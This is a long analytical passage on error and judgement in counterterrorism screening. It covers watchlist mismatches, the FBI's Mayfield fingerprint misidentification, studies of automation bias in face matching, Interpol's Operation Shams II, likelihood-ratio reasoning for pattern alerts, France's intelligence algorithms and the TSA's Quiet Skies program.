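The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the number of people on the watchlist at about 1.1 million as of August 2024. About 6,000 of them were Americans, according to *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, an article on the national security law website Just Security about the board's January 2025 report.

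Other sources give a much higher total. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*, a briefing for members of Congress, says that the screening centre does not publish the number and that media reports put it at about two million at the end of 2023. Reason gives a figure of nearly two million names. The gap between these totals and the board's is unexplained. A count of names should be higher than a count of people, because one person can have several names, but the briefing treats the two million as people. The board's figure is the better guide because it comes from the body that examined the program.

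About 40% of the people a search first flags are not the person on the list, according to the board's figure, as reported by Just Security. The share of correct matches is far higher than the one in a thousand in the worked example on rare threats, but a correct match here means only that the agency has identified the person.

The share of software alerts that are wrong may be higher than 40%, because the screening centre can count only the cases officers refer to it, and officers may dismiss the most obvious mistakes themselves. Suppose software produces 100 alerts and officers correctly dismiss 50 without calling the centre. If the centre then rejects 20 of the other 50, it will record a non-match rate of 40%, although 70 of the 100 alerts were wrong. The German passenger unit, which reviews every alert its software produces, rejects about 59%.

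Counts of encounters can also mislead. During the first Trump administration, officials cited 2,554 encounters between the Department of Homeland Security and people on the watchlist. According to another Just Security article, that number might include people whose identity nobody had confirmed, and might count the same person several times, especially an American whom officers had no legal reason to detain and who kept travelling.

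### Innocent travellers who matched

The article's example of repeated counting is Senator Edward "Ted" Kennedy, who had five encounters in about a month in 2004. Airline staff told him they could not give him a boarding pass, because a suspect on the list had used the name "T. Kennedy". The delays went on for weeks, even after his office contacted the Department of Homeland Security.

Airlines did the matching at the time, and a name alone was enough to delay a passenger. An initial and a common surname fit thousands of people, so the software had little chance of telling them apart. A birth date or a photograph of the suspect would have cleared Kennedy at once. Secure Flight, which later took over the matching, requires airlines to collect every passenger's full name, date of birth and sex.

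Identity checks would not have helped Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. When she went to San Francisco's airport in January 2005 for a flight to Malaysia, police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the No Fly list. She was the person listed, but an FBI agent had put her on the list by mistake when filling out a form in November 2004. The form asked the agent to mark the lists on which Ibrahim should not appear, and the agent marked the ones on which she should.

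Ibrahim sued, and the case took about eight years to reach trial. The agent learned of the mistake only when lawyers questioned him in 2013. The government conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security, and in January 2014 a federal judge ordered it to correct its records. Until the correction, any check of Ibrahim's identity would have confirmed the match.

Among Americans who complain about the watchlist, bad or outdated listings may be a bigger problem than mistaken identity. GAO examined 289 watchlist-related complaints from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. The government removed 88 of these people from the list, while 21 had been mistaken for someone else. Some of the 88 may have belonged on the list at first, since a person can come off it when circumstances change. The complaints may also miss cases of mistaken identity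 that were cleared up on the spot.

### Suspects whom searches missed

A search can fail because the watchlist record never reached the database that officers use. Route Fifty's *Watch list hobbled by data errors* (2007) describes an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general. Staff at the screening centre told the auditors that they had found 2,682 records that were not going to any of the databases used for frontline screening. Officers could not have received an alert from those records, even if they spelled the names correctly.

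Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on December 25, 2009. In November his father had warned the US embassy in Abuja that he might be involved with extremists in Yemen. Embassy staff reported the warning, but somebody misspelled the name, apparently by dropping a letter. When officials checked whether Abdulmutallab had a US visa, the search missed the one he had held since 2008.

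A 13-letter name with one letter missing is still 92% similar to the original, so even a fairly strict inexact search would have found the visa. But the misspelling has received more blame than it deserves. According to the White House's January 2010 review of the case, officials would have revoked the visa only if they had also put Abdulmutallab on the watchlist. Because they had not, screening at the airport in Amsterdam could not have matched him to the list either. His name was in the government's central database of terrorist identities, which is larger than the watchlist and feeds into it, but analysts had not combined his father's warning with other intelligence about a plot. President Barack Obama ordered changes after the attack, and a 2012 GAO audit examined both how agencies nominated people to the list and how they screened travellers against it.

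Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, was on the watchlist. Russia's security service had warned the FBI about him in March 2011 and the CIA later that year. The FBI's translation of the first warning spelled the surname Tsarnayev, and the warning gave 1987 or 1988 as the year of birth instead of 1986. Both spellings are reasonable versions of the same Russian name, and they differ by one letter, which gives a similarity score of 89%.

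A watchlist entry made after the warning to the CIA used the same misspelling of Tsarnaev's name. When he returned to the United States in July 2012 from a six-month trip to Russia, the entry did not alert the officers at the border. The House Homeland Security Committee investigated in 2014 and blamed the misspelling. The wrong birth dates would also have made a match harder. A search would have linked him to the record only if it accepted both a one-letter difference in the name and a one-year difference in the birth year.

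An alert might not have prevented the bombing. The FBI had already looked into Tsarnaev in 2011 and found no link to terrorism. An airport inspection might have given investigators a reason to look again, but the officer might equally have let Tsarnaev, a lawful resident, go home.

### Manual checks in the European travel authorisation system

The European Union plans to do much of this checking before people travel. Its European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will cover visitors who do not need a visa for short stays in 30 European countries. They will fill in an online form, and software will compare their answers with EU security and migration databases, data from the police organisations Europol and Interpol, and a dedicated watchlist. The software will also apply pattern rules. If nothing matches, the system will issue the authorisation automatically, usually within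 minutes.

The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS gives the identity check and the risk assessment to different reviewers. A match goes first to a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, whose staff have 12 hours to decide whether the applicant is the person in the data. If the match is false and there are no others, the system issues the authorisation. If the match is correct or doubt remains, the application goes to a national unit, normally in the country that supplied the data. That unit decides whether the applicant poses a risk, and it is not allowed to refuse anyone automatically because of a pattern rule.

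Applicants whose cases need this extra work should receive a decision within four days, according to the official website, as quoted by the travel site TripByTrip (2024). The wait can be up to 14 days longer if the national unit asks for more documents and up to 30 days longer if it wants an interview. The national unit may also have to consult other countries, which have 60 hours to reply. If a country does not reply in time, the regulation treats this as approval. This keeps applications moving, but an overloaded office could let a suspect through by failing to reply.

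Reviewers will have days to decide, whereas an officer at the roadside has to decide while the driver waits. But the reviewers will not have the traveller in front of them, and the application contains no fingerprints or photograph. They will have to rely mostly on names, dates and document numbers, which caused trouble in the American cases. An authorisation does not guarantee entry, so a border guard will check the traveller again on arrival.

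As of December 2026, ETIAS is not operating. The European Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of the year, but in August it postponed the launch without setting a new date, as Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* and Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported. In October, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told member states in a letter that the system would start in 2027, according to *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* in the Serbian newspaper Kurir. Poland expects a launch between April and June, Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reports. Until the system starts, nobody can measure how many applications will need a manual check or how many matches will prove false.

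## Checking fingerprint and face matches

Fingerprints and photographs can settle many identity questions that names and birth dates leave open. The simplest check is a one-to-one comparison, in which an officer decides whether a traveller is the person in a passport photo or a watchlist record. Police also run one-to-many searches, where software compares an unknown face or fingerprint with a whole database and returns the most similar records.

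### Why large databases produce convincing mistakes

*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes the steps that an association of American police chiefs recommends for face searches. An expert first judges whether the image from the investigation, called the probe, is good enough to use. Software then compares the probe with images of known people and lists the most likely matches, which an expert reviews in detail. Fingerprint searches work much the same way, except that an examiner usually marks features on the print first so that the computer can look for a similar arrangement.

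The software ranks candidates by similarity, and it can fill the list even when the right person is not in the database. The top candidate is only the record with the highest score, and it may be the wrong person.

A bigger database makes a convincing wrong candidate more likely. Suppose that a stranger's print has a chance p of resembling the probe closely enough to fool a careful examiner. If the database holds N strangers' prints, the chance that it contains at least one such lookalike is:

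chance of a lookalike = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has reliably measured p, the chance that any one print in a database is a lookalike. As an illustration, if p were one in ten million, a database of one million prints would have about a 10% chance of containing a lookalike. With 47 million prints, the chance would be about 99%, and there would be nearly five lookalikes on average.

A bigger database is also more likely to contain the person the police want, which is why they search large ones. The danger of a false match is greatest when that person is not in the database, because all the top-ranked candidates are then other people.

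### How the FBI matched the wrong man to the Madrid bombing

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to other countries through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI then matched the print to the wrong man.

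An FBI examiner marked features on the print and, on March 15, searched three databases, which covered people arrested for crimes, people fingerprinted for civil reasons such as government employment, and suspected terrorists. The FBI's system held the prints of more than 47 million people, and each search returned up to 20 candidates.

The next day the examiner compared the candidates' prints with the Madrid print and decided that the fourth candidate from the criminal database had left it. This was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985 over a car burglary, a charge that was later dropped. As was normal in the laboratory, the examiner did not compare the rest of that list.

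FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. A retired examiner with 35 years' experience verified this one on March 19, knowing that a colleague had already declared a match. The head of the unit also agreed, although he had not yet done his own full examination and the upper left part of the print had worried him from the start. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences, but neither had time to finish the comparison.

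The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing that linked him to the bombing and no sign of recent travel abroad. They looked for explanations that would fit the match instead of doubting it. One theory was that Mayfield had touched the bag in the United States and somebody else had taken it to Spain.

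On April 13 the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. It had not asked why the Spanish examiners disagreed or given the prints to a new examiner.

The head of the unit flew to Madrid for a meeting on April 21. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but also several differences, including in the upper left part of the print. He told them that this part came from a separate touch. Two of the three FBI officials at the meeting left expecting the Spanish police to change their minds, but two Spanish participants later told the inspector general that they had agreed only to look at the print again.

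In early May, journalists began asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee or destroy evidence. Agents arrested him on May 6 as a material witness, someone a court can detain because it needs their testimony. They did not have enough evidence to charge him with a crime.

On May 19 an independent, court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention on May 20, after two weeks in jail, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

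### What misled the examiners

Fingerprint examiners mainly compare the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Ten of these points in the Madrid print matched both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's unusually well. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so the search returned Mayfield's very similar print instead. In several places a ridge split on one man's finger and ended on the other's, but the Madrid print was often too unclear to show which.

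After finding the ten similarities, the examiners began to reason backwards from Mayfield's clear print, seeing its features in the unclear parts of the Madrid print. The inspector general called this circular reasoning. The examiners also relied on pores and other tiny details, none of which turned out to match Daoud's finger.

A rule requiring more matching points might not have helped, because an examiner who reasons backwards from the suspect's print can find the extra points. Spain and several other countries required 12, and the FBI examiners thought they had at least 15.

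An FBI rule should have stopped the examiners from declaring a match. Under the rule, a single difference between two prints excludes a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. The examiners explained every difference, and most of their explanations were plausible individually, but together they required too many coincidences. The weakest explanation was that a separate touch had left part of the print, even though the ridges and pressure were consistent across the gap.

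The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match, but they had learned of it, and of his work for a convicted terrorist, by the time the Spanish result arrived. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of a match to somebody without this background. The inspector general believed that these facts contributed to the failure to reconsider the match, but put more weight on the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence.

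### Recording features first and checking blind

The inspector general recommended that examiners document what they see in a crime-scene print before they compare it with a candidate's print. The examiner would mark each point and note whether the ridge there ends, splits or is too unclear to tell. If the examiner adds points after the comparison, or changes an unclear point to a definite one, a colleague can ask whether the change came from the crime-scene print or from the candidate's.

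This leaves a record when an examiner changes his mind. He can still do so, and a second look sometimes does reveal something. In the Mayfield case, investigators could compare the features first coded for the computer search with the examiners' later reading of them.

The other main recommendation was blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. The laboratory has to remove the first examiner's name and notes, and also send some pairs that the first examiner rejected or could not decide on. If it sent only proposed matches, the second examiner could guess the first one's conclusion.

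It is unclear whether blind verification would have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought that knowing the first result had tainted the second examiner's work. The inspector general found no compelling evidence of this, partly because the court's expert had made the same mistake without any pressure from FBI colleagues. But the court had appointed this expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the earlier result. A blind examiner would still have seen ten real similarities, but might have had less reason to explain away the differences.

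The inspector general also wanted the FBI to review old cases like Mayfield's, in which it had identified a suspect from a single print and a database search. The examiner found no match for the other prints from Madrid, and Mayfield had not left any of them.

### Candidate order in fingerprint searches

Mayfield was fourth on the computer's list, so the examiner had not simply accepted its first choice. Rank can still affect examiners, as Dror and colleagues (2012) showed in *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners 160 computer-generated lists each as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print. Each list had 15 candidates, which made 55,200 comparisons in all.

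The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. An examiner who stops at the first convincing candidate, as the FBI's examiner did, will miss any better one further down.

Rank is useful because good software usually puts the right person near the top. Shuffling the list would make a search take longer, since examiners would have to give every candidate the same attention, but it would also remove any reason to favour a print merely because of its position.

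### How often reviewers choose the wrong face

The average person gets 20 to 30% of comparisons between strangers' faces wrong, according to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*. Most people's confidence about recognising faces comes largely from experience with people they know.

Lists produced by software are harder still to check. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task from the Australian passport office, where staff look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. Participants saw an applicant's photo and eight candidates that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport images. Half the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds per list to find that photo or say it was absent.

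| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. Years in the job made no measurable difference. The specialists did better mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces, though they overlooked about as many real matches as everyone else.

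The researchers had shuffled the candidates, so rank cannot explain these errors. Ageing caused part of the difficulty. In a similar first experiment, the two photos of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. But participants also made many mistakes on lists without the applicant, where ageing could not have hidden a match. White and colleagues attribute the errors to the size of the database, because software that can choose from a million faces finds closer lookalikes than a researcher choosing by hand.

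The test included only seven specialists, and it differed from real work in important ways. Reviewers in a serious investigation can take longer than 18 seconds, and real matches are much rarer than one list in two. The researchers cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and they warn that people may overlook more matches when there are so few to find.

In ordinary policing, wrong matches have led to arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026.

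### How a stated match changes human judgement

Some systems go further than a list and tell the reviewer whether two faces match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) examined how this affects people's judgement. The researchers recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a simple check with celebrities' faces. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person.

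One group of volunteers saw only pairs of faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite one, so the researchers could measure the label's effect on the same faces.

They separated two possible effects. A label might make people worse at telling faces apart, perhaps by distracting them, or it might change how much similarity they require before they accept a match. If H is the share of real matches that people accept and F is the share of false matches that they accept, the two measures are:

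sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people distinguish the pairs better, and a lower c means they accept a match more readily.

| Label shown | Real matches accepted | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
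| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The clearest difference was between the two labels, with volunteers accepting 25% of false matches when the label supported the match and 17% when it did not. They became more willing to accept a match, but there is no good evidence that they became worse at telling matches from non-matches. The small differences in d′, which measures that ability, could be due to chance. Whether they believed that a computer or a human had supplied the label made no difference, although more of them said they distrusted human judgement.

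These were members of the public filling in a paper questionnaire, and half of the labels were wrong, a very poor error rate for real software. Other experiments have also found that labels sway people's decisions. In Fysh and Bindemann's earlier *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), participants did worse with a wrong label than with one that left the question unresolved. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues found a stronger effect when masks covered part of the face. That may matter in terrorism cases, since militants often cover their faces in propaganda.

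*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) used a more realistic mix, in which only 10% of pairs showed different people, and the system was always right. Participants who saw only the system's decision were biased towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Those who saw a similarity score were just as accurate overall. No participant got every pair right, although copying the system would have given a perfect score.

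In the most recent of these label experiments, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested whether making a decision first protects people against automation bias. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system's help improved their accuracy, most of all when they had seen the faces only briefly, but they still did worse on average than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. Deciding first therefore did not fully protect them, though the faces were no longer on the screen for them to check again before their final answer.

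Similarity scores on long candidate lists have given mixed results. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a probe image with three candidates, none of them a true match. Both the software's scores and background information, such as a criminal record, influenced their choices.

Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, found that showing similarity percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy. They tested 180 people on lists of 50 faces modelled on the system Italian police use. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in the list, and could bring the original back to compare. When the person was not in the list, they chose a wrong face in 28% of lists that showed a grid of faces and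 in about 40% of those that showed faces one at a time or in columns of four.

The scores may have mattered in some layouts. When faces appeared one at a time and the person being sought was not in the list, participants chose a wrong face in 24% of lists without scores, 44% with scores and 52% when the researchers told them to ignore the scores. Each figure comes from only 20 people, and a test of whether the effect of scores depended on the layout did not reach statistical significance. A larger experiment could show whether telling reviewers to ignore a score leads to more wrong choices.

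### Interpol's Operation Shams II

In June 2026, Interpol's Operation Shams II brought 28 officers and experts from 11 countries to Tunis for five days, according to Interpol's September 18 press release, *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026). They extracted 108,076 facial images from propaganda that jihadist groups had published. AI agents and scripts helped remove duplicates and poor images, which left 6,362 faces for Interpol's face recognition system.

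Interpol's facial recognition system returns a list of the most similar faces in its records. Trained officers then examine the images for distinctive characteristics, according to Interpol's fact sheet *Facial Recognition* (2024). In the Tunis operation, officers and analysts also reviewed the AI tools' output. By September, Interpol had identified 126 people, whom it calls foreign terrorist fighters, and still had thousands of images to process. Some leads were already supporting court proceedings, including a case against two detained suspects.

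The 126 matches were meant to enrich existing intelligence on suspects, so many of these people were probably already known to the authorities. A match can show that a known suspect appeared in a certain video, perhaps with certain companions, but not what the person did there. The unidentified faces don't show this either. Biometric Update's *Interpol builds huge database and IDs 126 terrorist suspects from face biometrics* calls all 6,362 of them images of terrorism suspects, but propaganda can also show hostages, bystanders and politicians.

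Interpol has not said how many of the 101,714 discarded images were duplicates and how many were too poor to search. If the software mistook two similar-looking men for one, it may have discarded the only usable picture of a suspect. Officers could have caught this by checking a sample of the discarded images, but Interpol does not mention such a check. TechRadar's *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images* points out that Interpol has not named the AI models or their suppliers either.

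Interpol also did not publish an error rate. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* defines two that would be useful. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them because their record ranks or scores too low.

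Interpol would also have to report how many candidates its officers rejected, how many matches a second officer checked without knowing the first result, and how many matches later proved wrong. Dividing the 126 identifications by the 6,362 images would not give a reliable match rate, because the officers had not finished searching the images and had added hundreds of pictures from Iraq.

Even a low error rate after review could matter. Suppose officers searched all 6,362 faces, nearly all of which belonged to people outside the database, and accepted a wrong candidate for 1% of these people. They would make about 63 false identifications, half the total number of identifications that Interpol announced. At 0.1%, they would make about six.

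## Judging whether a suspicious pattern or connection means anything

When a pattern rule or a chain of contacts produces an alert, the reviewer has to decide whether the behaviour has anything to do with terrorism, even if the software read the booking or telephone data correctly. The reviewer has only one record, and the person may not be on any list. Someone checking a fingerprint or a watchlist match, by contrast, has two records to compare and has to decide whether they belong to the same person.

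### How software picks out a person who is on no list

Suppose an agency knows of ten people who flew to the Turkish city of Gaziantep and crossed into Syria to join an armed group. Several of them bought one-way tickets, paid cash and booked less than three days ahead. An analyst can turn these details into a rule, and software will flag every booking that meets all the conditions. Some systems instead give points for each condition and flag bookings that score above a threshold. Such rules produced only about 2% of the German passenger cases in 2025.

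A contact chain starts from a suspect's telephone number. The software lists every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and analysts call each step a hop. In a 2014 report on the National Security Agency (NSA)'s bulk collection of American call records, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated how quickly a chain grows. If each number has 75 new contacts, the second hop reaches 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000.

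Many of these links come from numbers that thousands of people call, such as the taxi firm that connected a passenger with a suspect in an earlier example. If a fifth of the city calls the firm, a suspect's accomplices can be at most five times as likely as everyone else to have called it. A call to a private number that only ten people in the city have ever called is much stronger evidence. Good software therefore gives popular numbers little weight or leaves them out.

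The board found no case in which the call-records program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. This is evidence against collecting everyone's records for this purpose, but not against following up a suspect's close contacts, which investigators can do with ordinary court orders.

### How much a pattern should change the odds

Odds are a convenient way to combine a pattern with the base rate. If about one passenger in 100,000 intends to join the armed group, the odds before any alert, called the prior odds, are 1 to 100,000. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the pattern is among real cases than among innocent people:

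likelihood ratio = share of real cases with the pattern / share of innocent people with the pattern

odds after the alert = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose five of the ten known recruits, or 50%, meet the rule, compared with 0.1% of innocent passengers. The likelihood ratio is 500, so meeting the rule raises the odds that a passenger is a recruit from 1:100,000 to 1:200. The pattern is strong evidence, yet the rule still flags about 200 innocent passengers for every recruit.

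The two shares are the sensitivity and the false positive rate, so this method gives the same answer as the formula for precision. Odds are easier for a reviewer to use because each new independent fact requires only one more multiplication.

The agency can measure the share of innocent people who match the rule by running it on old bookings. The share of real cases that match is much less certain because it comes from only ten people. Five of the ten matched, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which puts the odds between roughly 1 to 530 and 1 to 120. Even this range is too optimistic if the analyst chose the conditions by looking at the same ten people, because a rule written to fit past cases usually fits them better than it fits new ones.

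### What the reviewer should ask

If the rule flags a nurse from Cologne, the reviewer should start with the source data. A travel agency may have entered her payment as cash although she used a card, or she may have booked her return with another airline. For a telephone link, the reviewer needs to know who was using the number at the time. *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis* (Yee, 2024) quotes a whistleblower on American drone strikes who described cases in which analysts attributed a phone to the wrong person and realised months or years later that it had always belonged to the target's mother.

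If the data are right, the reviewer should check whether the signs are independent or whether one fact has produced several of them. Suppose 80% of recruits buy a one-way ticket, compared with 20% of innocent passengers to Gaziantep, and the same shares apply to paying cash and booking late. Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the signs are independent, the three together have a ratio of 64 (4 × 4 × 4). But someone who hears of a death in the family may book late, pay cash at a local agency and buy a one-way ticket because they don't know when they will return. If 5% of innocent passengers on the route show all three signs, compared with about half of recruits, the combined ratio is only 10. Intelligence reports can mislead in the same way when two agencies pass on a suspicion that came from a single informant.

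The reviewer also needs to know how common the pattern is among innocent people, and this depends on which people are counted. The rule in the example has a likelihood ratio of 500 among all passengers, mostly because only 2% of them fly to Gaziantep. Among passengers to Gaziantep the ratio is only 10, but the prior odds are higher, at 1 to 2,000, because all the recruits in the example take this route. Both calculations give odds of 1 to 200. A reviewer who combined the ratio of 500 with the prior odds of 1 to 2,000 would count the destination twice and get 1 to 4.

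Next, the reviewer should look for an innocent explanation that fits. Gaziantep has long been a base for aid organisations working in Syria, so the nurse may have taken a job with one of them at short notice. A reviewer who knows the city will think of this sooner than one who knows only the rule. But an explanation that fits may still be false, since a recruit could also claim to be an aid worker.

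The last step is to look for a new fact that would help tell the explanations apart. The reviewer could ask the aid organisation whether it has hired her. If 40% of the innocent people the rule flags could show such a contract but only 1% of recruits could, a confirmed contract would lower the odds that she is a recruit from 1 to 200 to 1 to 8,000. A message arranging to meet a smuggler might be 400 times as common among recruits, in which case finding one would raise the odds from 1 to 200 to 2 to 1. Her religion would add almost nothing if most of the innocent passengers on the route share it. In the Mayfield case, the FBI gave weight to facts like religion after misidentifying a fingerprint.

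At odds of 1 to 200, a short records check may be worthwhile, but an arrest would almost always be a mistake. The reviewer should pass on the odds as well as a verbal conclusion. Yee cites experiments by Irwin and Mandel in which about a quarter of experts were inconsistent when translating terms like "likely" into numbers. An officer who reads that a link is "likely" may therefore think it much stronger than the reviewer intended.

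### The French algorithms

France lets its intelligence services look for patterns in connection data from the country's telecommunications networks. These data record, for example, who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A law of July 2015 allowed this as an experiment to detect terrorist threats, and Parliament made the practice permanent in 2021. The officials involved call each set of rules for finding these patterns an algorithm.

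The first algorithm did not start until October 2017 because the services and their overseers spent two years adjusting it. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 65* (2020), the record of a defence committee meeting, the government told Parliament that the algorithm still produced too many alerts and needed extensive changes in its first months. By July 2020, three algorithms were running. They used the kind of data that appears on a telephone bill, such as calls, text messages and voicemail checks, and kept it for at most 24 hours.

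An algorithm that produces fewer alerts is not necessarily better. Stricter conditions may have removed mostly innocent people, but they may also have removed real suspects whose behaviour was less typical. To find out, the services would have to examine a sample of the people the new version no longer flagged.

The algorithms now combine several clues, including a person's location, the types of website they visit and the people they contact. Sabine Thillaye, the member responsible for examining the latest bill in committee, said that the algorithms only sort data and do not learn from them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 52*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice has ruled out self-learning systems for the pattern rules applied to air passengers. A fixed rule is easier to review because the reviewer can see which conditions the person met.

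An alert does not immediately tell the intelligence service whom it concerns. Jourda (2026), in *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire*, an opinion for the Senate's law committee, describes the procedure:

- A unit under the prime minister, the GIC, runs the algorithm. The intelligence services cannot see the data it processes.
- When the algorithm produces an alert, the service asks for permission to lift the person's anonymity.
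- An independent oversight commission, the CNCTR, gives its opinion, and the prime minister decides.
- If the answer is yes, the GIC identifies the person and collects the data behind the alert. The service has 60 days to use them before it must destroy them.

The GIC immediately destroys data that did not cause an alert. The second authorisation exists mainly to control the number of alerts and to stop a faulty algorithm from exposing many people's data at once. It also means the commission first considers the pattern without a name, which may make prejudice less likely, although locations and websites can hint at a person's background.

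The procedure also provides some feedback. An algorithm is first authorised for two months, and each renewal lasts four. To renew it, a service must report how many detections the algorithm made and analyse how relevant they were. The prime minister's office and the commission therefore receive the figures needed to estimate precision. The public does not, because the results are classified and Jourda's opinion gives the number of algorithms but not the number of alerts.

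Eight algorithms have entered service since 2017, and six are still running. Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) also reports six, citing a government report to Parliament on the detection of terrorist threats. Some of the six may not concern terrorism, because since 2024 the services have also been able to use algorithms against foreign interference and threats to national defence.

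Official assessments are mixed. In 2020 the government said the algorithms had identified people who posed a terrorist threat, revealed contacts between such people and helped investigators decide where to look. It published no cases that outsiders could check. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of both houses that oversees intelligence, examined some of the rules and found the technique promising, but wrote that not all the algorithms had produced the expected results. Each algorithm takes about 18 months to design. Jourda, who chairs the committee, largely repeats its findings and so does not provide an independent assessment.

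The review also depends on a small staff. CNCTR (2025), the oversight commission's ten-year history, lists nine members and 22 staff. The commission deals with requests for every kind of surveillance, and there were 835,744 of them in ten years. Its president told Jourda that the commission was already at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make matters worse.

In June 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the use of full web addresses in the algorithms, which Parliament had allowed in 2021. An address can reveal what somebody is reading, and the law had not limited which ones the services could analyse. The government proposed a narrower version in April 2026. As it stood in the Senate in May, the bill covered addresses related to the threat, such as a terrorist group's website, addresses that people were probably using for it, and addresses whose technical features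 revealed a targeted threat, such as a cyberattack. It also extended the use of the algorithms to serious organised crime until July 2029.

The National Assembly adopted the final text on July 1. The Constitutional Council rejected a challenge to the bill ten days before it became the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026). SocialMag's *LPM : le Conseil constitutionnel valide les dérogations écologiques sans filet* (2026) reports that the council upheld wider powers of digital surveillance, which presumably include the return of web addresses. Web addresses could strengthen an alert considerably, but journalists and researchers also read terrorist propaganda, and reviewers will have to tell them apart from recruits.

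### Quiet Skies

In the United States, the TSA used pattern rules in a program called Quiet Skies until 2025. Its analysts wrote the rules from intelligence about how terrorists travel, and software at Customs and Border Protection applied them to people who had recently been abroad. The people it flagged were not on the watchlist, but they received extra screening on later flights for a limited time. Air marshals also followed some of them through airports and onto planes.

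The Boston Globe revealed the program in July 2018. The marshals' checklist of behaviour to record included whether the passenger fidgeted, slept or had a "cold penetrating stare". They had followed a businesswoman who had travelled through Turkey, a flight attendant and another federal law enforcement officer. In August the newspaper reported that, according to TSA officials, the marshals had watched about 5,000 Americans since March and found none of them suspicious. The agency later stopped recording ordinary behaviour by passengers who did nothing suspicious.

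These 5,000 fruitless observations suggest that the rules were imprecise, but they do not prove that everyone was innocent. If the odds had been 1 to 200, as in the Gaziantep example, the group would have had about 25 real cases. A marshal might not have recognised any of them, because a terrorist who is only travelling to a meeting can sleep or read like anyone else. Watching passengers on a plane therefore added little evidence either way. Fidgeting is so common among nervous flyers that its likelihood ratio must be close to 1.

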